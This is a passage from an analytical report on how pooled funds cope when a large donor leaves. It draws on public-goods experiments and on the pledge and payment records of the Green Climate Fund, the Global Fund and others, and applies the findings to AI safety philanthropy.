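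Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor players would not make up for the rich players' inaction, and the payoffs gave them little reason to. A poor player who gave €2 in each remaining round would finish with €14 if the group succeeded, the same as the average result of giving nothing and taking the 50% gamble. Paying part of a rich player's share as well would have left the poor player worse off, on average, than gambling. Smaller donors to a pooled fund may be in a similar position when the anchor donor stops paying, if an equal share of the old budget is already about as much as the work is worth to them.

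Groups did much better when players could announce twice how much they planned to give, even though the announcements weren't binding. Seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded under this condition. The unequal groups promised €32.60 on average for the last three rounds and gave €31.80.

These groups all knew exactly how much they needed. Barrett and Dannenberg found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that cooperation collapses when players don't know where the threshold is. A fund trying to keep a particular laboratory open can name the sum it needs, so it has a better chance of getting other donors to cover a loss than a fund for AI safety research in general.

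### Large early gifts and matching

Outside the laboratory, researchers have tested whether a large gift encourages other people to give. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 well-off households in Florida on behalf of a new university research centre. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money, and promised half the groups a refund if the total fell short. The table combines the groups with and without the refund offer.

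| Money already raised | Households that gave, out of 1,000 | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | $15.70 | $581 |
| 33% | 64 | $26.06 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 82 | $39.76 | $3,260 |

When the early gift was larger, more households gave and each gave more. Raising it from 10% to 67% of the goal added $1,700 of early money per computer and led each group of 500 households to give about $1,340 more in total. If the effect also ran in reverse, a fund that lost a large early gift would also lose other people's gifts. The experiment can't establish this, because no household saw a donor withdraw. The larger early gift also left less to raise, so some households may have given more because the goal looked within reach.

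If people held back mainly because they feared the campaign would fail, early money should have mattered much less to those who could get a refund, but it mattered about as much. List and Lucking-Reiley think a more promising explanation is that donors who are unsure how good a charity is treat a large gift as a sign of quality. If so, other donors learn little about a fund when one leaves because its investments have collapsed, but a donor that leaves after reviewing the fund's grants may persuade them to leave too.

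A large donor can also offer its money as a match. The Long-Term Future Fund, an AI safety fund, raised money with a match in 2023. Fundraisers often assume that a match encourages others more than a plain gift does. In *Matched Fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2010) tested this assumption by sending four versions of a letter to 14,000 operagoers. They worked with the Bavarian State Opera, which was raising money for a children's project and had a donor willing to give €60,000.

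| What the letter offered | Average gift | Average gift plus match |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a large donor | €74 | €74 |
| €60,000 already given | €132 | €132 |
| 50 cents added per euro | €101 | €151 |
| One euro added per euro | €92 | €185 |

Announcing the large gift without a match nearly doubled the average gift. Matching then reduced what people gave themselves, because a donor who wants the project to receive €100 needs to give only €50 if someone else doubles it. Slightly more people responded to the matched letters (4.2% against 3.5%), but the announcement alone still raised the most from the people who received the letters, about €4.60 per letter against €4.20 and €3.90 for the two matching offers. If a large donor would give only as a match, the opera would still have been better off accepting than having no large donor.

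Poorer donors may respond differently. Matching raised total giving by 37% in a 185,000-person experiment in Kyrgyzstan, according to Steffen Huck's summary *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, which attributes the difference to poor donors' greater sensitivity to price. Large foundations are more like the operagoers in this respect, though they also negotiate with each other about who pays for what.

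### From students to institutions

Most of these players were students who earned small sums, about $21 on average in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment and $34 in Fehr and Gächter's. Huck and Rasul cite a study by Benz and Meier that compared the same people's behaviour inside and outside the laboratory. People were slightly more generous in the laboratory, but those who gave more there also tended to give more outside. That supports using such games to study individual donors, but it is weaker support for applying them to foundations and governments, whose staff spend other people's money and have to justify their decisions.

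People may also choose negotiators who are tougher than they are. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had groups elect representatives to play the climate game for them. Voters favoured players who gave less and left others to make up the difference. A foundation's board could likewise prefer a programme director who waits for other funders to give first.

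The largest difference between institutional donors and laboratory players is that the donors know one another and can talk. Talking is one of the few things that reliably increase giving in the laboratory. One experiment in Ledyard's survey found that 31% of players contributed without discussion and 71% with it. Keeping players in the same group has a less consistent effect. Fixed groups gave less than reshuffled ones in Andreoni's experiment, but about twice as much in Fehr and Gächter's.

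A dozen AI safety funders who can phone each other should therefore cooperate better than a dozen anonymous students, at least while they agree on what is worth funding. They can also judge a fund's grants themselves, so they need to rely less than a Florida household on someone else's gift as a sign of quality. Small donors who rely on the anchor donor's vetting are more like the households in this respect.

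Students play ten rounds in an hour or two, while a fund replenished every three years would take three decades to complete ten. The steady decline in contributions seen in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how fast a real fund would shrink. The evidence that many people give less when others give less is more useful, because it bears directly on the first replenishment after a large donor leaves. None of these experiments removed a large contributor partway through, so applying them to donor exit is an inference.

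## How does a pledge become money, and how much is lost on the way?

In the climate game, the unequal groups gave about 98% of what they had promised a few minutes earlier. Governments and foundations take years to pay, so more can go wrong. A donor announces a pledge, signs an agreement with the fund and then usually pays in instalments. The fund then has to approve grants and pay them out before a researcher or clinic can spend the money.

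Most of the evidence comes from three international funds. The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects in developing countries, and the Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol helps developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate. AI safety funds publish far less about which donors have paid.

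### From an announcement to a signature

The headline total of a replenishment can overstate what donors have promised. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) lists a total of $10.64 billion for the second replenishment, but $142 million of this is a notional credit for donors who pay early. The total also includes loans at face value. In the previous round, France lent $349 million, which the fund counts as equivalent to an $87 million gift.

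A donor can also announce a larger pledge and pay less each year. The Netherlands raised its Global Fund pledge from €180 million to €195.2 million, according to Euronews (2026), but spread it over four years instead of three. That works out at €48.8 million a year, down from €60 million. The European Commission pledged €700 million over four years, about 26.5% less per year than before, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*.

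The Green Climate Fund aims to turn every pledge into a signed agreement within a year. On 31 July 2026, nearly three years after the 2023 pledging conference, donors had not signed agreements for $489 million pledged to its second replenishment. One French loan accounted for more than 90% of that.

Most of the money missing from the Global Fund's seventh replenishment, which covered 2023 to 2025, was pledged but not signed into agreements. The *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (Global Fund, 2026) reports that the fund had received $11.9 billion, or 86% of pledges, by 31 March 2026, leaving about $1.9 billion missing. Donors had signed agreements for $12.24 billion, so roughly $1.6 billion of the gap was unsigned and only about $0.3 billion was signed but unpaid.

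Domestic politics explains many of the delays. A Global Fund update for its February 2026 board meeting describes new governments reassessing what their predecessors had offered, and staff watching donor countries' budget processes for signs of trouble. Sometimes a government is still willing to pay but has lost the source of the money. France has abolished budget mechanisms that traditionally paid for its Global Fund contributions, according to Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact*.

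### From a signature to cash

A signed agreement usually comes with a payment schedule, and schedules differ a lot. By July 2026 Sweden and Austria had paid their whole pledges to the Green Climate Fund's second replenishment, while Italy had paid none of its €300 million. Italy had not necessarily broken its pledge, since the round runs until the end of 2027.

The payment schedule determines how much a fund can lose if a donor leaves, because the fund generally keeps what it has received and risks only the unpaid part of the pledge. The United Kingdom and Germany together accounted for about $2.3 billion, or 46%, of the $5 billion that the Green Climate Fund was still waiting for.

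Until recently the fund could rely on donors to honor signed agreements. The GCF Observer Network's *Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026), a statement by civil society groups that follow the fund, reports that an unnamed donor made a "massive cut" to a pledge it had already signed. The groups call the cut unprecedented and say no fund policy provides for it.

Some governments pay with promissory notes, which are written promises to hand over cash when the fund asks for it. The Green Climate Fund counts deposited notes as paid. The World Bank, which holds money as trustee for many international funds, lists them separately. The World Bank (2024) reported $489 million in uncashed notes for the Clean Technology Fund, which supports low-carbon energy and transport, and $353 million for the related Strategic Climate Fund. Both funds date from 2008.

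Exchange rates can change the value of a pledge even if the donor pays every yen or euro. Japan pledged ¥165 billion to the Green Climate Fund's second replenishment and had paid half by July 2026. The fund's tables list the other half at $612 million, using a reference rate set in 2023, but at the July 2026 rate it would bring in $524 million. Germany also had half its pledge left to pay, and that €1 billion had gained about $73 million in value, which offset most of the loss on the yen.

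These swings can be large compared with a fund's yearly results. In its audited accounts, the Green Climate Fund (2026) reported a net loss of $476.5 million for 2024 and a net gain of $110.5 million for 2025. It attributed the improvement to unrealised currency gains, higher investment income and an accounting gain on money that donors still owed.

### From cash to grants

Even after cash reaches a fund, grantees may wait years for it. A loan-financed fund parallel to the Clean Technology Fund had committed $835 million to projects by September 2025, but the World Bank had transferred only $31 million of that to the development banks running the projects. The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, had transferred $286 million by June 2025 and still held $1.6 billion, according to the World Bank (2025).

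Large AI funders have a similar gap between approving grants and paying them. Manifund cites a September 2026 report by Inside Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts approvals, so it could meet the goal before paying out most of the money.

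An approved grant can also fall through. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 recommendations on 30 September and withdrew one of them three days later because of the recipient's public statements. The recipient kept an earlier, faster grant, but the funders will not pay the rest.

### Missed targets, unpaid pledges and slow spending

To someone waiting for a grant, all of these problems look alike, but they have different causes and remedies.

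A fund misses its target when donors pledge too little, even if they all pay in full. The Global Fund wanted $18 billion for its eighth replenishment, covering 2026 to 2028, but had pledges of $12.65 billion by March 2026. Unless donors pledge more, it will fall at least $5.35 billion short.

An unpaid pledge is money that a donor promised but has not delivered, such as the $1.9 billion missing from the seventh replenishment. It can do more damage than missing a fundraising target by the same amount, because the fund may already have made plans that rely on the money.

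A fund that spends slowly holds money it has not yet passed on, and that money can keep it running for a while after a large donor leaves. In June 2025, the Pandemic Fund had $975 million available for new grants, more than three times the total it had transferred by then.

Unspent money also gives donors a reason to pledge less next time. The Multilateral Fund reports that its budget rose from $540 million for 2021–2023 to $965 million for 2024–2026. In December 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complained that the fund was underspending (*EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2025). In July 2026 governments discussed an expert estimate that the fund would need $1.28–1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Australia and the United States said the last round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand objected to the large sum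 left over, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Developing countries, including China and Indonesia, wanted the next round to match the experts' estimate.

A fund can also make its budget look larger by including leftover money. Only $475 million of the Multilateral Fund's $540 million budget for 2021–2023 was new contributions, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022).

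### Conversion rates compared

The table below gives the share of promised money that had arrived by a stated date. It includes three smaller funds. CREWS (2026) pays for early warnings of dangerous weather in poor countries, and the Global Concessional Financing Facility (2025) makes loans cheaper for countries that host many refugees. The third is the UN's new fund for loss and damage from climate change, with figures from Climate Funds Update (2026).

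| Fund and round | Date | Promised | Paid | Conversion rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Climate Fund, initial round | July 2026 | $9.32B | $9.31B | 99.9% | Green Climate Fund |
| Green Climate Fund, first replenishment | July 2026 | $9.87B | $9.85B | 99.8% | Green Climate Fund |
| Green Climate Fund, second replenishment | July 2026 | $10.50B | $5.52B | 53% | Green Climate Fund |
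| Clean Technology Fund | March 2024 | $6.31B | $5.73B | 91% | World Bank |
| Strategic Climate Fund | March 2024 | $3.53B | $3.00B | 85% | World Bank |
| CREWS | March 2026 | $142M | $142M | 99% | CREWS |
| Global Concessional Financing Facility | June 2025 | $1.03B | $1.02B | 98% | Global Concessional Financing Facility |
| Loss and damage fund | March 2026 | $817M | $446M | 55% | Climate Funds Update |
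| Global Fund, seventh replenishment | March 2026 | about $13.8B | $11.9B | 86% | Global Fund |
| Global Fund, eighth replenishment | March 2026 | about $11.5B | $0.92B | 8% | Global Fund |
| Multilateral Fund, contributions for 1991–95 | 1996 | about $536M | about $471M | 88% | see below |

These rates mean little without the age of the round. The 8% for the Global Fund's eighth replenishment is slightly above the 7% and 5% that the two previous rounds had reached at the same stage. The 86% for the seventh is below the 95% and 92% that the fifth and sixth had reached by that stage. If the seventh had kept pace with the sixth, the fund would have had about $800 million more.

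The funds also calculate payment rates differently. If the World Bank counted promissory notes as paid, as the Green Climate Fund does, the Clean Technology Fund's payment rate would rise from 91% to 99% and the Strategic Climate Fund's from 85% to 95%. The Global Fund measures payments against "adjusted" pledges, which come to about $11.5 billion for the eighth replenishment, compared with the $12.65 billion that donors announced. Some of what donors announce may never reach the fund. i-Base's *Global Fund announces $11.3 billion in pledges for 8th round of funding* notes that one donor holds back part of its pledge for technical assistance.

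Cancelled pledges distort conversion rates the most. Suppose donors promise a fund $10 billion, one of them cancels $1 billion and the rest pay in full. The conversion rate is 90% if the fund keeps the cancelled pledge in its total and 100% if it removes it. The Green Climate Fund no longer counts the pledges the United States cancelled, so its near-perfect rates for the older rounds cover only the donors who stayed.

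Donors have failed to convert about 8.5% of their pledges over the Global Fund's history, according to Welch and Laub's *Multilateral Funding Tracker*. That is a reasonable guide to the usual loss on government pledges when no anchor donor leaves, though the Global Fund has staff who chase payments and a long record to show donors.

### When members owe the money

The Multilateral Fund instead uses assessed contributions. Governments agree on a budget, and each developed country owes a share set by a fixed formula. If pledges went unpaid mainly because they were vague, this system should largely solve the problem.

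UNEP's *Note on the status of the Multilateral Fund* reports that by 1996 countries had not paid $64.7 million, or about 12%, of what they owed for 1991 to 1995, the fund's early years. The fund expected to collect only $1.4 million of that debt, but $66.7 million of the $86.4 million outstanding for 1996. So payments a few months late would probably still arrive, but those a few years late were almost certainly lost.

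UNEP's *Decision XVI/37* (2004) notes that some developed countries still had never paid anything or had paid less than one year's contribution. A contribution formula also doesn't bind a national legislature. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel money for the Montreal Protocol as part of a plan to take back $437 million already appropriated for international bodies, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

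One advantage of assessed contributions is that unpaid amounts remain recorded as debts. The Multilateral Fund's 88% includes countries that had stopped paying, so it may be a fairer measure than the Green Climate Fund's 99.9%.

### Private pledges

Private donors can be reliable when they sign agreements with a fund. By September 2025, the Global Fund had signed 60 agreements worth $1.22 billion with private donors for its seventh replenishment. Private donors also made 84% of the $185 million in extra pledges it raised for that round after November 2022.

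Many philanthropists instead announce a sum to give away through their own foundation. In 2020 Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030 through the Bezos Earth Fund. By June 2026 the fund had allocated 28% of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jeff Bezos' $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* (2026). Spending fell to $183 million in 2025 and recovered to at least $400 million in 2026. The fund would have to average $1.8 billion a year to allocate the remaining $7.2 billion in four years.

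The pledge's deadline is 2030, and officials say they will meet it. They attribute the slow pace to care in choosing the right organisations at the right time. Changes in federal support also slowed some of the work. The fund had committed more than $37 million to electric school buses while federal incentives supported the same goal. After the government delayed or halted its support, the fund's later grants for buses totalled $6 million.

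A donor can also have a financial reason to wait. If $100 million earns 5% a year, it grows to about $128 million in five years. Waiting then does more good if a dollar granted in five years achieves more than about 78% of what a dollar granted now would. That condition is hard to meet in AI safety, where research may be useful only if it arrives before the systems it concerns. Research groups also can't hire with money that a donor is still investing.

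The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this money seems not to have materialised and that the figure has disappeared from the foundation's website. Giving that much in 2025 would have made it the fifth-largest funder in Manifund's tally, ahead of the Tactical Opportunities Fund. A foundation that makes its own grants doesn't owe the money to any particular fund, so no trustee reports the shortfall if it gives less than it announced.

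## What happened to the Green Climate Fund when the United States stopped paying?

The Green Climate Fund publishes every government's pledges and payments, so outsiders can follow a donor's exit year by year. The United States stopped paying in 2017, resumed under President Biden, then cancelled its unpaid pledges in 2025 and gave up its board seat in 2026. Other governments pledged much more than before in the first funding round after 2017, but no such increase has followed the second US exit, and the United Kingdom has halved its pledge.

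| Date | What the United States did | Pledges standing | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Pledged $3B under President Obama | $3B | $0 |
| January 2017 | Made a second payment of $500M | $3B | $1B |
| 2017–2020 | Paid nothing under President Trump | $3B | $1B |
| By August 2023 | Paid another $1B under President Biden | $3B | $2B |
| December 2023 | Pledged a further $3B | $6B | $2B |
| Early 2025 | Cancelled everything it had not paid | $2B | $2B |
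| January 2026 | Left the fund and its board | $2B | $2B |

### The first round, 2014 to 2018

In 2014, 45 countries, three regions and the city of Paris pledged $10.3 billion to the new Green Climate Fund. The American pledge made up 29% of the total and was twice the size of Japan's, the next largest.

The fund needed signed agreements for $4.7 billion before it could start work, but it had only $4 billion by the deadline, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. slow to give aid pledged to climate fund* (2015). The United States was among at least twelve countries that had not yet delivered on their pledges. The fund approved its first projects in November 2015.

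President Obama started the transfer of the second $500 million in his last three days in office. On 1 June 2017 President Trump criticised the fund and announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. His administration made no further payments. In June 2021 the Green Climate Fund listed $8.31 billion of the $10.3 billion pledged as confirmed. Apart from $11 million pledged by Colombia and Peru, the unconfirmed money was all part of the US pledge.

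Exchange rates made the shortage worse. Most other donors had pledged in euros, pounds, yen and other currencies that then fell against the dollar. Their pledges were worth $7.3 billion at the rates the fund fixed in 2014, but about $6.1 billion at the rates it fixed in 2019. Including the $1 billion that the United States had paid, the fund's pledges were worth as little as $7.1 billion, compared with a headline total of $10.3 billion.

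In July 2018 a board meeting ended without approving any projects, and the executive director, Howard Bamsey, resigned. The fund was running low on money, but in October the board approved 19 projects worth $1.038 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2018), which brought the fund's portfolio to $4.6 billion. Disagreement among board members therefore explains the July failure better than a lack of money does. But the fund could afford only two or three more rounds of approvals that size.

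### How much the other donors added in 2019

At a conference in Paris on 25 October 2019, 27 countries pledged $9.8 billion for the next four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Green Climate Fund*. Later pledges brought the total to $9.87 billion from 32 countries and two regions, but the United States pledged nothing.

The table lists the largest pledges, including loans, in each donor's own currency, based on the Green Climate Fund's records. The 2023 column shows the original pledges.

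| Donor | 2014 | 2019 | Change | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £720M | £1,440M | +100% | £1,623M | +13% |
| Germany | €750M | €1,500M | +100% | €2,000M | +33% |
| France | €774M | €1,548M | +100% | €1,610M | +4% |
| Sweden | SEK 4.0B | SEK 8.0B | +100% | SEK 8.0B | 0% |
| Norway | NOK 1.7B | NOK 3.6B | +113% | NOK 3.2B | −11% |
| Japan | ¥154B | ¥165B | +7% | ¥165B | 0% |
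| Canada | C$300M | C$300M | 0% | C$450M | +50% |
| Italy | €250M | €300M | +20% | €300M | 0% |
| Australia | A$200M | none | −100% | A$50M | returned |

The United Kingdom, Germany, France and Sweden each doubled their pledges and together supplied about four-fifths of the increase. Among smaller donors, Austria raised its pledge from €26 million to €130 million, and South Korea raised its pledge from $100 million to $200 million.

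Thirteen other countries that had pledged in 2014 did not pledge in 2019. Australia was the only large donor among them, with a 2014 pledge worth $187 million. The other twelve, including Mexico, Peru and Czechia, had pledged about $32 million in total. Australia pledged again in 2023, at a quarter of its original amount.

Whether the remaining donors made up for the United States depends on the exchange rates used. The fund's published totals convert each round at that year's rates, which understates the increase because the dollar was stronger in 2019. The right-hand column below converts both rounds at 2019 rates, with an approximate rate for the Australian dollar.

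| | Each round at its own rates | Both rounds at 2019 rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 round without the United States | $7.3B | $6.1B |
| 2014 round with the $3B US pledge | $10.3B | $9.1B |
| 2019 round | $9.9B | $9.9B |
| Added by the other donors | $2.5B | $3.7B |
| Replacement rate for the $3B pledge | 85% | 125% |

In the published totals, the 2019 round was 4% smaller than the first round, but 35% larger if the US pledge is left out of the first. At constant exchange rates, it was 8% larger than the first round with the US pledge and 61% larger without it. The constant-rate figures are the better guide to how donors behaved, because governments decide their pledges mostly in their own currencies.

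Both replacement rates compare the increase with the full American pledge, of which the United States had paid only a third by then. The increase from other donors was several times the $1 billion that the United States had paid, but less than the $6 billion it might have given if it had stayed and doubled its pledge, as the large European donors did.

### The American return and the second exit

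The fund was still short of money after the 2019 round. Its board approved $2.9 billion of projects in 2021 but only $1.42 billion in 2022, when the fund was short of commitment authority, the amount it is allowed to promise to new projects (Climate Funds Update, 2026). The United States still owed $2 billion, more than the board approved in 2022. By August 2023 the United States had paid $1 billion of that, and the fund's confirmed total for the first round had risen to $9.31 billion.

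The other donors made most of their pledges for the second replenishment at a conference in Bonn in October 2023. The United States pledged another $3 billion two months later, at the UN climate summit in Dubai. The Business Standard's *US pledges $3 bln for green climate fund at COP28* reported that the pledge depended on Congress authorising the funds. Congress was divided, and the fund never received any of the money.

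In early 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the United States' $3 billion pledge to the second replenishment and the unpaid $1 billion of its 2014 pledge. In the fund's accounts, the total for the 2014 round has dropped from $10.3 billion to $9.32 billion, and the United States no longer appears among the donors to the second replenishment. Over eleven years the United States promised $6 billion and paid $2 billion, about 8% of all the money that donors had paid in by July 2026.

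The United States formally withdrew from the Green Climate Fund on 8 January 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country would no longer fund "radical organizations" such as the GCF, according to E&E News' *US ditches world's biggest climate fund*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States' Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026) linked the decision to the American withdrawal from the UN climate convention. A Green Climate Fund (2026) statement explained the next day that only parties to the convention can be represented on the board. The fund said its work would continue as before. The administration had already cancelled the American pledges a year earlier, so the withdrawal did not reduce the fund's money further.

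### The United Kingdom halves its pledge

The cancellation left the United Kingdom as the largest donor. On 12 May 2026 the British government told the fund that it would cut its pledge for 2024–2027 from £1,623 million to £815 million. The new pledge is 43% less than the one it made in 2019. Civil society groups had already complained of a "massive cut" without naming the United Kingdom as the donor responsible.

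The United Kingdom's amended agreement, which cancelled half its pledge, took effect on 18 August, so the fund's July tables still include the full amount. Removing the cancelled half lowers the second replenishment from $10.5 billion to $9.5 billion and raises its conversion rate from 53% to 58%, although no new money has arrived. The United Kingdom had already paid £655 million, so the fund can expect only £160 million more from it in this round.

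At the board's summer meeting, Kairos Dela Cruz, who represents civil society in developing countries, argued that the United Kingdom still legally owes the money because it signed an agreement, according to civil society notes in GCF Watch's *DAILY UPDATES* (2026). The groups' claim that the cut was unprecedented is doubtful because the United States also appears to have failed to pay money it had signed for. The Congressional Research Service counted more than $10.2 billion in signed pledges in April 2019, a total the fund could have reached only by including nearly all of the American $3 billion. African members asked for a policy on arrears, and the board postponed the subject to its next meeting.

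### Why approvals rose while pledges fell

Project approvals reached a record $3.26 billion in 2025, the year of the American cancellation. In October 2026 the fund announced a second record year (Green Climate Fund, *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year*, 2026). The board had approved $1.33 billion by July, so it must have approved at least $1.67 billion in October, more than at any earlier meeting.

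The Green Climate Fund also continued to receive project proposals. In its August 2026 report to the UN climate convention, it counted 39 new ones since January 2025. Staff had processed 16 of them within a nine-month limit and expected to meet it for 22 more. They now respond to early project ideas in under two months on average, down from more than two years.

Faster processing and the timing of the American loss both help explain the records. The fund approves projects against money it has secured, and the $3 billion pledged in 2023 had never arrived. Cancelling that pledge reduced what the fund might finance later but did not affect the money for projects under review. Climate Funds Update reports that the fund began 2026 with more than $4.1 billion available to commit. After $3 billion of approvals and the British cut, little of that would have remained for 2027.

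In July 2026 the board adopted a new way of calculating how much the fund can commit. Staff use models to estimate how large a reserve the fund would need to survive a bad period, and everything above that reserve becomes available for new projects. By the fund's estimate, this freed more than $4 billion, about as much as the United States had cancelled. Board members from rich countries welcomed the change, but those from developing countries thought the fund was too young to rely on such models, and the board agreed to test the method first. The method brings in no new money, so the fund now has a smaller reserve if another large donor leaves.

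Approvals are also a poor measure of what countries have received. By July 2026, the fund had paid out $6.9 billion of the $20.4 billion it had approved since 2015.

### The next replenishment

The shortfall will be more apparent in the next round. The fund plans to approve $2.7–3.0 billion a year through 2028, but after the British cut, the second replenishment provides about $2.4 billion a year. Donors would have to pledge more to sustain the planned rate of approvals.

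The Green Climate Fund's board launched the fund's third replenishment, which will cover 2028 to 2031, on 2 July 2026 (Green Climate Fund, *Arrangements for the third formal replenishment of the GCF*, 2026). It planned a first consultation for the last quarter of 2026, further meetings in 2027, and a pledging conference by the end of that year. Solomon Islands made the first pledge on 12 November 2026 (Green Climate Fund, 2026).

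Board members disagree about who should replace the missing money. According to GCF Watch, rich countries asked for pledges from wealthier developing countries and private sources, and the French member regretted that Gulf states had given nothing in 2023. The Saudi member replied that climate finance should reflect historical emissions. Developing countries insist that rich countries have a legal duty to pay. France accepts a duty to provide climate finance but says it can meet that duty through other funds.

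Staff also proposed removing limits on how much of the round donors can provide as loans. Developing countries objected that this could add to their debts. More loans would also inflate the round's headline total.

The Adaptation Fund, a smaller UN climate fund, also fell short at the November 2026 climate summit, raising $50.2 million against an annual target of at least $300 million. The United Kingdom, France, Canada, Italy and Australia pledged nothing, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*.

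### Did the American exit cause these changes?

The 2019 increase came in the first round after the United States stopped paying, and it was big enough to cover the loss. The large European donors raised their pledges, whereas donors who give only when others give would have cut theirs. But four countries exactly doubled their pledges, which looks more like agreement on a common target than four separate calculations of how to fill a $3 billion gap. The American exit may have helped persuade governments to adopt that target, but they also had other reasons to give more. Rich countries had promised to increase climate finance over time, and the fund had grown from no projects in 2014 to billions of dollars' worth by 2019.

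The 2023 round gives a rough comparison. The United States had started paying again by then, and the other donors still raised their original pledges by about 15% at constant exchange rates. If they would have done the same in 2019 without the American exit, ordinary growth explains about $0.9 billion of the $3.7 billion increase. The remaining $2.8 billion, close to the size of the American pledge, is better read as a ceiling on the effect of the exit than as an estimate, since a new fund's second round would probably grow faster than its third anyway.

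There has been no sign of a similar response since 2025. The other donors' pledges totaled $10.64 billion, including credits for early payment, in both January and July 2026, although the fund accepts new contributions at any time. Governments rarely reopen their pledges in the middle of a round, so the 2027 conference will be a fairer test.

The British cut probably had little to do with the United States. The government waited more than a year after the American cancellation, and it was cutting aid of all kinds. Gabbatiss (2026), in *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor*, estimates that the government's wider plans roughly halve annual climate finance after adjusting for inflation and accounting changes. Mafalda Duarte, the fund's executive director, told the board that the United Kingdom was reducing aid to spend more on security. The American exit may have made the decision less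 embarrassing, but the aid budget would have been under pressure anyway.

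## What happened to global health funds when their largest government donor cut back?

The administration that cancelled the American pledges to the Green Climate Fund also reduced its support for three global health funds, but it treated each differently. The three are the Global Fund; Gavi, which buys vaccines for children in poorer countries; and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). CEPI pays for research on vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, so it is the closest of the three to an AI safety fund.

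The table compares the amount each fund sought with the amount it raised. The Global Fund depends most on the United States, which made about 36% of its latest pledges, while CEPI has received about 6% of its money from the United States.

| Fund and period | Target | Raised | Share of target | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, 2026–2028 | $18B | $12.64B by October 2026 | 70% | Pledged $4.6B, down from $6B |
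| Gavi, 2026–2030 | $11.9B | close to $9.5B | 80% | Refused to give more, then agreed to release $600M |
| CEPI, 2022–2026 | $3.5B | just over $1.5B at the 2022 summit | 43% | Pledged $150M and exceeded it |
| CEPI, 2027–2031 | $3.6B | at least $1.3B by September 2026 | 37%, still raising | No regular funding since 2025 |

### The Global Fund's smaller round

Donors pledged $11.34 billion at the Global Fund's summit in Johannesburg on 21 November 2025, according to the Global Fund (2025). That was $3 billion less than in 2022, by i-Base's count. Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025) reports that the American pledge fell from $6 billion to $4.6 billion. That $1.4 billion cut accounts for just under half of the drop. France, Japan and the European Commission had not yet pledged, and several other governments had reduced their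 pledges.

According to the Global Fund's list of summit pledges, Germany pledged €1 billion, down from €1.3 billion in 2022, and Canada pledged C$1.02 billion, down from C$1.21 billion. The United Kingdom cut its pledge from £1 billion to £850 million. Australia, South Korea and the Gates Foundation repeated their earlier pledges of A$266 million, $100 million and $912 million, respectively. India raised its pledge from $25 million to $30 million. The increases were far too small to offset the cuts.

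Later pledges brought the total to $12.64 billion, according to UA.News' *Dr. Mark Dybul to lead the Global Fund from 2027*. The American share could be a problem, because US law caps the country's share of the fund's contributions.

### Cutting grants that had already started

The Global Fund's more urgent problem in 2025 was unpaid pledges from the previous round. The United States had paid only $1.8 billion of its $6 billion pledge by July, according to Devex's *$1.4B Global Fund cuts hit over 100 countries*, and other donors were behind too. The fund could not simply award fewer grants. Its board had already approved $12.45 billion by mid-February, or 95% of what it had set aside for countries, according to Aidspan, which monitors the fund.

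In the middle of the year the fund told countries that it would take back $1.43 billion, about 11% of their allocations for 2024–2026. The United States still owed much more than that, $4.2 billion, so managers evidently expected a good part of the American money to arrive. In a presentation to the board, published by the Global Fund, they argued that they had to protect the fund's cash while it was unclear how many pledges donors would pay. Their caution looks justified so far, since about $1.9 billion of that round's pledges was still unpaid in March 2026.

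The 11% cut was harder to absorb because it came midway through the grant period. A country that had spent its grant evenly since January 2024 had about half of it left by the middle of 2025, so losing 11% of the whole grant meant losing about 22% of what it could still spend.

According to its inspector general's review, the fund used a formula that reduced the money each country was projected not to have spent, so countries lost different percentages of their grants (Global Fund). Suppose two countries each have a $100 million grant, and by the cut-off date one expects to have spent $60 million and the other $40 million. If the fund takes a quarter of the unspent money, the first loses $10 million and the second $15 million.

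A formula like this is practical because a fund can't easily recover money that clinics have already spent. It also spares programmes that are fully under way. But it takes the most from countries that started late, which may have had a good reason, such as careful planning. Aidspan (2025) reports that the fund aimed its cuts at unspent money to shield the countries with the greatest need. The fund cut South Africa's allocation by 16%, from R8.5 billion to about R7.1 billion, according to GroundUp's *Global Fund to cut R1.4-billion to SA for HIV, TB and malaria*.

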